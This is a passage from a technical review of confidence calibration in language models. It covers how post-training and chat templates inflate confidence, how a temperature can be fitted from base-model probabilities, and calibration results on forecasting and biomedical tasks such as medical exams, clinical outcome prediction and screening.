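OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report was an early public record of calibration getting worse after post-training. According to Müller and colleagues, the report documents the higher ECE but does not examine how the probabilities shifted. Since then, researchers have used open-weight models to study individual training stages.

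Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with *supervised tuning*, which trains on example responses by minimising log loss, were both fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had both supervised tuning and *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses, was clearly miscalibrated.

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues report similar results for Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The research institute Ai2 released the three models, which are successive stages of one training process. The corrected figures use a temperature fitted without labels, by a method explained below.

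| Training so far | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Preference tuning added | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

Preference tuning raised the error before correction by ten points, and correction removed nearly all of that increase. The Brier scores after correction are almost identical with and without preference tuning. Preference tuning seems to have inflated the confidences without destroying the information in them, and temperature scaling can correct that inflation. The last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made no measurable difference.

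Supervised tuning also harmed calibration, leaving an ECE of 0.149 even though it minimises log loss. This may be because its training examples are mostly conversations, and minimising log loss should in theory produce calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the *chat template*, the markers that divide a prompt into user and assistant turns. They tested six base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU, running each post-trained model with and without the template.

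| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template | Wrong answers, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 25.5% |

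On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.131 and the template added 0.027. The template's effect is easier to isolate because the model's weights stay the same, while the other comparison treats all of post-training as one change. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe two explanations from earlier work for why post-training worsens calibration: the models that score responses during training tend to score confident ones higher whether or not they are right, and training on preferences concentrates probability on a single answer.

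The base models may be even better calibrated than the table suggests. Of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues publish, 15 are multiples of 1/285, so the test probably had about 285 questions. The noise floor would then be around 0.05 or 0.06, and all the base models except Gemma 3 27B are close to it or below it. A correction could not visibly improve them. (The ECE is described as covering all four options, but the values fit the top option alone. A saturated model with 42% wrong answers would score about 0.42 on the top option and 0.21 over all four.)

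### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They showed each post-trained model a question with the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 with stated percentages and 0.27 with phrases such as "high" and "very low". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22.

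They recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence, and found that this lowered ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. The benefit was this large partly because they asked about all four options of each question in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and anything that lowered confidence would help. The effect also appeared on open-ended questions but was mostly smaller. An analyst who changes the framing has to refit the correction, and will probably find less error left to remove.

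A related experiment shows how far one model's error can move after temperature fitting. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and fitted a temperature of 3.3 to its first answers. They then asked again, showing or hiding the first answer and sometimes adding advice from an imaginary second model with a stated accuracy. They compared the model's new confidence in its first answer with the value Bayes' rule gives for combining its first confidence with the advice.

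| First answer | Advice | Confidence minus Bayesian value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | 0.00 |
| Shown | None | +0.21 |
| Hidden | Disagrees | −0.30 |

The model, the questions and the temperature are the same in every row. Seeing its own answer made the model overconfident by 0.21, and contrary advice made it underconfident by 0.30. A temperature fitted to single questions is unreliable in a longer conversation.

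### Comparisons that change several things

Larger models in a family usually have lower calibration error before post-hoc calibration. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results with the chat template, ECE fell by 35% from the smaller to the larger Llama, by 43% for Qwen3 and by 42% for Gemma 3. The share of wrong answers fell by almost as much, at 33%, 38% and 39%. The two Qwen2.5 models in Hu's test show the same pattern, although Hu ran the larger one partly at reduced numerical precision. Larger models are wrong less often, but when they are wrong, they seem to be nearly as overconfident as smaller ones.

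Nakkiran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a broader set of models. Among overconfident models, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration error, except that accuracy limits how large the error can be. They found no relation among base models that answered directly. They note that earlier studies found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

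In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 post-trained models whether one variable directly causes another. The five largest models (31 to 72 billion parameters) identified causes better than the seven smaller ones (4 to 14 billion) on five of the six datasets. The larger models were still miscalibrated, and models often gave an option a probability close to 1 whether or not it was right.

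Harder questions also raise the calibration error that models start with. Müller and colleagues measured higher ECE on mathematics and expert science questions than on the mostly factual questions of MMLU. One would expect this of saturated models, since their ECE follows their error rate.

Comparisons between providers are the hardest to interpret. Müller and colleagues found saturated confidences in some reasoning models and well-spread confidences in others. The two groups came from different providers, which also differ in data, training methods and much else. Hu tested a reasoning model derived from Llama-3.1-8B and found an ECE of 0.109, compared with Llama's 0.368. The reasoning model had different training, could reason before answering, and made far fewer mistakes (18.5% against 46.4%), so the lower ECE can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Hu also found a lower average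 ECE in four models built specifically for moderation, but these used their own prompts and answer tokens. The biomedical comparison of BioMistral with Mistral-Instruct, in the next section, needs similar caution.

### Fitting a temperature from the base model

If the base model is calibrated and the post-trained one isn't, the base model's probabilities can take the place of labels. Luo and colleagues call their version of this idea *Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment*:

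1. Run the base model and the post-trained model on the same unlabelled questions.
2. Keep only the questions on which both choose the same option.
3. Find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.
4. Apply that temperature to every new question.

The third step minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the questions kept:

Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ · log(pᵢₖ / qᵢₖ(T))

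where pᵢₖ is the base model's probability for option k on question i and qᵢₖ(T) is the post-trained model's probability after division by T. This is ordinary temperature fitting with one change. Instead of a single correct option, each question has a list of probabilities that say how likely each option is to be correct.

Questions on which the two models disagree would make the fitted temperature too high. Suppose the base model answers B with a confidence of 0.6 and gives A only 0.1, while the post-trained model answers A. The base model's confidence describes how often B is right, but the post-trained model's answer is probably right more often than 0.1 suggests, because post-training usually improves accuracy. Matching the two sets of probabilities would raise the temperature to push the post-trained model's confidence in A as low as possible. When Luo and colleagues fitted the temperature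 for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on the disagreements alone, it kept rising. Fitting it on all the questions left the model underconfident.

They state that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. This is true with two options but not always with more. For example, if the post-trained logits for four options are 2, 1.9, −5 and −5, and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, a finite temperature fits better because it keeps the probability on the first two options. Their experiments do show an upward pull on the temperature, but the proof doesn't fully explain it.

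Dropping the questions on which the two models disagree introduces two biases of its own. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, so the base model may be underconfident on the questions kept, which would make the temperature too high for them. The post-trained model is probably less accurate on the questions left out, which would make the temperature too low for those. The two biases partly offset each other.

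On MMLU, Luo and colleagues compared their method with ordinary temperature scaling on labelled examples. They fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, using that subject's small validation set, and averaged ECE over the subjects.

| Model | No correction | Fitted without labels | Fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
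| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.249 | 0.093 | 0.086 |

Across all 11 models, the average ECE was 0.200 before correction, 0.089 with the unlabelled method and 0.087 with labels. The labelled fit was better for seven models and the unlabelled one for four. Every model finished between about 0.08 and 0.10, regardless of its starting error. The noise floor explains most of this, because a subject with 250 test questions spread over ten bins has a floor of about 0.07. As in Hu's test, the gains differ almost entirely because the starting errors differ. The test also can't show which method is better, since both end close to the floor and the labelled fits used few labels.

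The base model can come from a different family than the post-trained model. When the two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the base model's confidence applies to both. On MedMCQA, fitting GPT-4o's temperature lowered its ECE from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B as the base model, 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B, the best calibrated of the three. The method needs the post-trained model's option probabilities, so it doesn't work with interfaces that hide them.

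Results on free-text answers to TruthfulQA, with P(True) as the confidence, were much less convincing. ECE for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell only from 0.472 to 0.254. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct it fell from 0.310 to 0.052, but only because the temperature moved the confidences close to 0.5. The log loss after correction was 0.698, slightly worse than the 0.693 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

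### Underconfident forecasts

Questions about future events give some of the clearest examples of underconfidence. *Extremising* a forecast multiplies its log-odds by a number above 1, which is equivalent to using a temperature below 1. With a multiplier of 1.5, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.78 and a forecast of 0.50 does not change. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that both extremising and Platt scaling moved its forecasting system's probabilities away from 0.5 and lowered the Brier score. Platt scaling applied to the average of several forecasts gave the lowest score. The largest improvements came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8.

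Averaging is a likely cause of the underconfidence. If several forecasts are each based on part of the evidence, their average is less extreme than a single forecast based on all of it. Even if each forecast were calibrated, the average would still need a correction.

Single forecasts from language models are more often overconfident than underconfident, but this can depend on the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that most models put too high a probability on events they considered likely. When prompted to write the forecast as a narrative, however, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Temperature scaling cannot change a probability of 50%, but Platt scaling could correct these forecasts by adding an offset of 1.39 to the log-odds.

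The starting error also does not explain the gain in one forecasting study. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), three models stated probabilities for future events and began with almost the same ECE.

| Model | ECE before | After Platt scaling | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.032 |

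Qwen3-32B gained less than half as much as the other two because more of its error remained after correction. Platt scaling may be unable to fit the pattern of its errors, or the errors may have differed between the calibration and test questions. The correction also raised Claude's accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% because the offset moved some forecasts across the 50% line, which temperature scaling could not have done.

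### The newest models

Almost all the evidence on the leading models of 2026 comes from third parties, and the developers' own recent reports contain no calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give one reason to expect models to remain overconfident. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so training for high benchmark scores rewards confident guesses.

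Outside tests find large calibration errors in recent commercial models before any post-hoc correction, including in the stated confidences of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the agreement scores of Claude Opus 4.6, both described earlier. These tests don't measure how much of that error a single temperature would remove.

An analyst can roughly guess the gain from calibration before fitting anything. If nearly all of a model's confidences are close to 1, its ECE will start near its error rate, and a correction of the right shape can reduce the ECE to about the noise floor. GPT-4.1-mini fits the first half of this rule, since it got 15.3% of the items wrong in Hu's test and had an ECE of 0.146. The rule would have failed badly for OLMo, so it helps to check the distribution of confidences first, which requires no labels.

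## Calibration in biomedical tasks

The previous section attributed most differences in gain to a model's initial error. Biomedicine offers a wide range of tasks for testing that explanation, from exam questions to patient records, and some of the models have had extra training on medical literature. Rasmussen and Qin, whose method of scoring label text was described earlier, provide the most direct comparison of fitted temperatures.

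### Sorting sentences from medical abstracts

In one study, three 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral family sorted sentences from abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, into BACKGROUND, OBJECTIVE, METHODS, RESULTS and CONCLUSIONS. Software that does this well could speed up *systematic reviews*, in which researchers gather and assess all the studies on a question. One model is a base model, and another, Mistral-Instruct, is its instruction-tuned version. The third is BioMistral, whose developers trained an older version of Mistral-Instruct further on biomedical articles.

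Rasmussen and Qin fitted temperatures for BioMistral and Mistral-Instruct on 200 sentences and tested them on another 200. For the fitting, they used summed scores and minimised log loss. They used two prompts and three levels of numerical precision, giving six results per model.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Average fall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 1.25 to 1.67 | 0.099 to 0.188 | 0.061 to 0.105 | 0.058 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
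| Mistral-Instruct | 2.23 to 4.64 | 0.243 to 0.309 | 0.066 to 0.098 | 0.200 | 2.7 to 4.2 |

After calibration, both models had an average ECE of about 0.08, and a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about the same. With five labels, the top confidence can't be below 0.2, so the answers can fall in only 12 of the 15 bins. If 200 answers are spread evenly over those bins, sampling noise by itself produces an ECE of 0.08, and an uneven spread would lower it a little. Chance would typically move a single result by about 0.02 in either direction. The calibrated values therefore show no clear miscalibration in either model, and Mistral-Instruct gained more because it started with twice the error.

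The small test sample also affected the starting errors. On the 2,000 sentences of the main test, average ECE before correction was 0.098 for BioMistral and 0.237 for Mistral-Instruct, both about 0.04 lower than on the 200-sentence sample. Sampling noise could explain BioMistral's difference, but it adds little to an error as large as Mistral-Instruct's, so the 200 sentences were probably also somewhat harder than average.

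In Hu's moderation test, a model's initial calibration error mostly followed its share of wrong answers. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference here, because BioMistral labelled 67% of the 2,000 sentences correctly and Mistral-Instruct 68%. Mistral-Instruct's confidences were more extreme. With one of the prompts, its log loss was between 2.12 and 2.36, worse than the 1.61 it would have got by giving each of the five labels a probability of 20%.

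The base model's results depended heavily on the prompt. Its ECE was about 0.07 with one prompt and 0.12 to 0.22 with the other. With the second prompt, its accuracy was 33% to 40% of the sentences, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. A base model's calibration on ordinary questions evidently does not carry over to every prompt.

### How the scoring rule reversed the comparison

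Rasmussen and Qin then scored the same 2,000 sentences by averaging each label's token log-probabilities instead of summing them. Mistral-Instruct's average ECE fell from 0.237 to 0.096, and BioMistral's rose from 0.098 to 0.290. The reversal appeared with both prompts at all three precisions. It also appeared in log loss and the Brier score, which do not use bins, so the choice of bins did not cause it. Neither model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

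They suggest this may be a temperature effect. The labels have three to five tokens, so averaging acts roughly like a temperature between 3 and 5. One prompt put the sentence in triple quotation marks and the other left it plain, and the results for each fit this explanation closely.

| Model and prompt | Fitted T for summed scores | Raw ECE, summed | Raw ECE, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, quoted | 4.01 to 4.64 | 0.261 to 0.270 | 0.022 to 0.041 |
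| Mistral-Instruct, plain | 2.23 to 2.59 | 0.196 to 0.221 | 0.148 to 0.172 |
| BioMistral, quoted | 1.44 to 1.67 | 0.087 to 0.117 | 0.253 to 0.299 |
| BioMistral, plain | 1.25 to 1.44 | 0.063 to 0.104 | 0.296 to 0.329 |

Mistral-Instruct with the quoted prompt needed a temperature of just over 4, and averaging had roughly the same effect. The other three combinations of model and prompt needed less, so averaging flattened their confidences too far. The less correction a combination needed, the more averaging harmed it. BioMistral's highest ECE was 0.329, when it got only 29.5% of the sentences wrong. Overconfidence alone can't push ECE above the error rate, so some of its confidences must have been too low.

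If this explanation is right, fitting a separate temperature for each scoring rule would remove most of the reversal. Rasmussen and Qin did not fit temperatures to the averaged scores, so this remains untested. Some difference could remain because the labels differ in length.

The comparison also can't show how biomedical training affects calibration. Rasmussen and Qin acknowledge that BioMistral descends from a different version of Mistral-Instruct than the one they tested. They ran Mistral-Instruct without its chat template, which may have changed its confidences. They chose the two prompts with an automated search that used only BioMistral and scored 29 candidates on 100 sentences from the test data. The scoring program sometimes dropped the first token of a label. Prompts chosen this way may favour BioMistral, and one was selected specifically for its good calibration.

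### Lower precision and local use

Hospitals may want to run a model on their own computers to keep patient data on site. *Quantization* makes this easier by storing the model's weights with fewer bits. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB for its weights at 16 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

Quantization had little effect on BioMistral and Mistral-Instruct. Going from 16 to 8 bits changed their accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, while the base model's accuracy changed by up to 4.2 points. Results at 4 bits were mixed, but there was no drastic decline. BioMistral's ECE was slightly lower at 4 bits, but Rasmussen and Qin calculated no intervals for ECE and do not treat this as an improvement.

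The fitted temperatures were similarly stable across precisions. Rasmussen and Qin searched a grid of temperatures, each about 16% higher than the last, and changing the precision never moved the best temperature by more than one step. Changing the prompt moved Mistral-Instruct's best temperature by three or four steps. Analysts should therefore refit the temperature after editing the prompt, and at least check it after quantizing the model.

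When labels are plentiful, a much smaller model may be a better choice. PubMedBERT, a 110-million-parameter classifier trained on about 176,000 labelled sentences, got 83% of its test sentences right and had an ECE of 0.072 before any correction. Its test sample had equal numbers of each class, so the comparison with the Mistral models is only approximate.

### Partial credit on thirteen datasets

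In many biomedical tasks, a model extracts several items from a text, and its answer can be partly right. *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* measures calibration on such tasks with *Flex-ECE*, a version of ECE that gives partial credit. Flex-ECE values are not comparable with ordinary ECE values because a confidence that matches the expected share of credit can be far higher than the probability that the whole record is correct, as in the earlier example of a trial report with five fields.

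The study covers nine language models on the 13 datasets of BLURB, a collection of biomedical language tasks. Before correction, average calibration error (Flex-ECE) ranged from 23.9% for extracting the patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes of trials to 46.6% for identifying relations between things such as drugs and proteins. Confidence estimates based on agreement among sampled answers had an average error of 27.3%, compared with 42.0% for the models' stated confidence and 44.2% for a hybrid of the two. Medicine-Llama3-8B, a medical model, had the lowest average error, at 29.8%, but Flan-T5-XXL, a general model, ranked first on five of the 13 datasets.

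After isotonic regression or histogram binning, the best average errors were between 0.1% and 4.1%. The lower end is hard to believe if the errors were measured on new answers. On 1,000 right-or-wrong answers with 70% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated map that gave every answer the same confidence would show an average error of about 1% from sampling noise alone. Reaching 0.1% would take more than 100,000 answers. Partial credit and an accuracy close to 0 or 1 both reduce this noise, but probably not by enough in most datasets.

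However, both maps can reach zero error on the answers used to fit them, as they did in Khan and Misri's experiment. The abstract of the BLURB study mentions no separate test set, and it reports the lowest average errors, which are below typical ones. The study provides good evidence that these models need calibrating, because their errors were large before correction, but only weak evidence of how well the correction works.

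### Predicting outcomes from a few dozen patients

Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested whether correction leads to better medical decisions. They gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B the records of 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes, then asked for the outcome of a new patient whose record followed. They used the probability of the answer's tokens as the probability of the outcome.

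| Outcome | Patients | Share with the outcome | Range of decision thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days from sepsis | 1,205 | 16% | 5% to 30% |
| Spread of gastric cancer to lymph nodes | 462 | 56% | 30% to 60% |
| A particular subtype of acute leukaemia | 584 | 12% | 2% to 15% |

Before correction, nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. To correct them without extra labels, Bigan and Dufour left out each example patient in turn, predicted that patient's outcome from the others, and fitted a map to these predictions. They then tested the map on 400 other patients and repeated the procedure with nine separate sets of example patients.

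They judged the maps by the Brier score and by *net benefit*, which measures how good the resulting decisions are. A doctor treats every patient whose probability is at least some threshold t, and

net benefit = (patients correctly treated / n) − (patients needlessly treated / n) · t / (1 − t)

where n is the total number of patients. A threshold of 5% means that the doctor considers missing one case as bad as treating 19 people needlessly.

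After correction, the Brier scores were about as good as those of the best conventional methods, which Bigan and Dufour did not correct. Isotonic regression and beta calibration gave clearly higher net benefit than Platt scaling. On the gastric cancer and leukaemia data, Platt scaling led to worse decisions than no correction because it squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow interval.

This can happen even as the Brier score improves. Suppose 48 of 400 patients have a disease, and the model flags 80 patients, 40 of whom have it. The threshold is 5%.

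| Probabilities | Flagged patients | Other patients | Brier score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Near 1 | Near 0 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| Squeezed | 0.22 | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| Calibrated | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.095 |

The squeezed probabilities have the right average and rank the patients as before, but all of them are above 5%, so the doctor treats all 400 patients regardless of the model's output. The raw probabilities are badly calibrated, but the doctor can still act on them because any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the model's yes answers from its no answers. The problem is worse for rare outcomes because their thresholds are usually low and can easily fall outside the squeezed range.

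Bigan and Dufour do not specify whether they applied Platt scaling to the probabilities or to their log-odds. If they used the probabilities, that may explain the squeezed values in the table, which Platt scaling then reproduces exactly with a slope of 1 and an offset of −2.25. Software that penalises large slopes will favour such a map when fitted to only ten patients. Beta calibration uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which are far apart when the probabilities are near 0 and 1, so even a small coefficient keeps the two groups distinct. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of squeezed probabilities, but not a strong reason to avoid Platt scaling on the log-odds.

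Beta calibration was preferred overall because isotonic regression created ties that slightly lowered AUROC. Beta calibration's average curve over the nine sets of example patients was reasonably good, but the curves for individual sets varied widely. This variation matters because a hospital with ten patients has only one such set.

The experiment also made rare outcomes easier to handle than they would be in practice, because Bigan and Dufour chose each set to match the full data's share of each outcome as closely as possible. Ten sepsis patients chosen at random would include no deaths about 18% of the time, leaving no basis for fitting a map to the risk of dying.

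### Token probabilities on medical exams

Exam questions have more balanced answers and come in much larger numbers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 2,522 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. They recorded each model's answer letter, its stated confidence from 0 to 100, and the probability the model assigned to its letter. For each model, they picked the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

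| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above the token threshold | Right below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |

Token probability distinguished right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did in all nine models, and this result held on other exams in English, Chinese and French. Typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 in every model. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues found similarly little variation across 12 models and five specialties, with average stated confidence differing by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers.

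About 72% of GPT-4o's answers were above the token threshold. That threshold rounds to 100%, which is another reason to save unrounded probabilities. The accuracies above and below the thresholds are slightly optimistic because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same questions.

The advantage of token probabilities was less consistent for calibration. Token probabilities had a lower Brier score than stated confidence in all nine models. Bentegeac and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but the Brier score also improves with better discrimination. Some of the larger models had a lower calibration error with stated confidence. As in Hu's test, token probabilities may still be the better scores to correct because they discriminate better, but Bentegeac and colleagues did not fit any corrections.

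*Perplexity*, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, did worse than the answer letter's probability alone. For Llama 3.1 70B, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the letter's probability. Most of the response's tokens belonged to a fixed sentence that the prompt required, so they carried little information about the answer.

Smaller models had larger calibration errors, mostly because they made more mistakes. Phi-3-Mini had the largest error, at just over 0.40, and got 43.5% of the questions wrong. GPT-4o got 11% wrong, and its error was below 0.10. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. Even the strongest models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had low accuracy and were overconfident on its clinical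 problems, and the smaller models were less accurate and more overconfident.

Models for medical tasks can also be underconfident. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned with a method that restrains confidence. During training, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.819 to 0.986, while its average confidence stayed at 0.84. Its ECE therefore rose as the model improved. If the F1 score is treated as accuracy, a temperature of about 0.4 would raise the average confidence to match it.

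### Clinical specialties

A model that is calibrated over a whole exam may not be calibrated on its cardiology questions. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties and concluded that calibration and discrimination both depend on the specialty and the type of question. The most reliable of its main confidence scores was *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely ten sampled answers spread over the options. Biomedical models did not consistently have better uncertainty estimates than general ones.

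A specialty can look worse calibrated just because it has fewer questions, so the differences between specialties are harder to interpret than this conclusion suggests. Six common specialties had 145 questions each, and the other five had between 106 and 372. With 70% accuracy and ten equally full bins, the noise floor for ECE is about 0.10 for 145 questions and 0.06 for 372.

For some comparisons, Testoni and Calixto average ECE with the Brier score and call the result calibration. But the Brier score also rises as questions get harder. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence has a Brier score of 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.24 at 60%. Its ECE is zero in both cases, so the combined measure would differ by 0.075 between two specialties with those accuracies, even though the model is equally well calibrated in both.

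The questions for the common and the less common specialties also come from different datasets. Mistral-7B got 40% to 53% right in the common specialties and 70% to 79% in four of the less common ones. This difference probably reflects the exams more than the fields of medicine. A separate correction for each specialty makes sense only if the signed gaps clearly differ and each specialty has enough labels, as with Laya's question types.

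Testoni and Calixto (2026) added a patient's sexual orientation or religion to 2,364 medical questions and tested nine models. Describing the patient as homosexual consistently lowered performance, and combining sexual orientation with religion changed calibration in ways that their separate effects did not predict. A temperature fitted to questions without such descriptions would not correct these errors, and pooled ECE could hide them.

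### Screening papers and people

In screening tasks, relevant cases are rare. For a systematic review, for example, reviewers must read thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few studies that qualify. A calibrated model can help them decide when to stop reading, because the sum of its probabilities over the unread abstracts is the expected number of relevant ones remaining.

*Temperature-based calibration of pretrained language models for automated systematic review screening* (Chan, He and Verspoor, 2025) compares three ways to set the temperature for screening. The models were BERT and its biomedical version BioBERT, two small language models, fine-tuned on data from 8,608 reviews with more than 540,000 abstracts. An ordinary single temperature worked best for reviews on topics like those in the training data. A more flexible method, parameterized temperature scaling, tended to overfit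 the calibration data.

Their third method gives each review its own temperature, based on how unusual its topic is. The model represents a review as a list of numbers x, and the *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far this list is from the training average μ:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where Σ describes how the training reviews vary. A difference counts for more in a direction in which the training reviews were all alike. This method had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar topics. It needs no labels from the new review, which is an advantage because a new review starts with none.

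Temperature scaling can change the sum of many probabilities, as the earlier example of two patients showed, and the change can be large when relevant papers are rare. Suppose 1,000 unread abstracts each have a probability of 0.005, so that about five are relevant. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, which raises each probability to 0.066 and the expected number of relevant papers to 66. A temperature that corrects overconfidence among the abstracts most likely to be relevant could therefore make a stopping rule based on this sum unreliable.

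Screening people for illness can produce calibration errors that temperature scaling cannot correct. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (2026) used GPT and Gemini models to predict which students would screen positive on a depression scale. It reports a calibration slope and intercept, which correspond to the slope and offset of Platt scaling on the log-odds. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

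| Model | Slope | Intercept | Corrected value of a 0.50 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.89 | −0.95 | 0.28 |
| Gemini | 1.04 | −1.21 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | −1.39 | 0.20 |

The slopes were all close to 1, so the probabilities had about the right spread, but they were much too high and needed an offset to correct them. The logistic regression had the largest offset of the three models, so this kind of error is not specific to language models.

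Post-hoc calibration can also make calibration worse when a model is already well calibrated. In *Label leakage unmasked* (2026), an audit of autism screening with a conventional model, Platt scaling raised ECE from 0.021 to 0.033 and log loss from 0.538 to 0.549. Isotonic regression lowered both slightly.

### Whether biomedicine is a special case

If medical content itself made models less calibrated, a model's calibration on medical questions should be worse than its accuracy would predict. Three separate studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which allows a rough check.

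| Test | Share of wrong answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general exam questions | 31% | 0.167 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | About 38% | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Hu's moderation test | 46% | 0.368 |

The medical exam falls between the other two on both measures. This agreement is only suggestive, because the studies used different prompts and different versions of calibration error, but it shows no sign of a separate medical effect. Medical tasks also have no typical temperature. The values in this section range from about 0.4 to 4.6, and the next section describes a MedQA case that needed a temperature near 48.

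Rare outcomes and unequal label lengths had large effects in these studies, but both occur in many other fields. Fraud detection also has rare outcomes, and labels can differ in length in any field.

Unreliable labels may be a bigger problem in medicine than elsewhere, because experts disagree and patients with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Bigan and Dufour found three pairs of gastric cancer patients with identical records in which the cancer had spread in only one patient of each pair. No correction can separate such patients, so the best a model can do is give both the right intermediate probability.

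Errors in the answer key make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions and reports a confidence of 0.95, but the key is wrong for 5% of them. The model's answers will match the key only about 90% of the time, so a correction fitted to that key will lower its confidence by about 0.05, even though the original confidence was accurate.

Some of the speech-language pathology questions in *Mind the Gap* may have wrong answers in the answer key. All ten models got between 27% and 35% of these questions right, where guessing would get 25%, but most of them got over 75% right in occupational therapy. Testoni and Calixto note that the dataset's creators had seen similarly low scores. The questions may just be unusually hard, but an expert should check the answers before anyone uses them to fit a temperature.

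Biomedical training had no consistent effect on accuracy in the same study. Averaged over the other ten specialties, an 8-billion-parameter biomedical model got 70% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 68%. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the biomedical one got 81% and Llama 3.1 got 83%.

Biomedical training could still improve calibration, depending on when it happens. BioMistral's developers trained it on articles after instruction tuning, and such training normally minimises log loss on text. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right, this later training might undo some of the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes, which would fit BioMistral's low temperatures. A test would need to compare BioMistral with the older Mistral-Instruct it came from, using prompts chosen without either model and a separate temperature for each scoring rule.

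## What error remains, and whether the correction holds on new data

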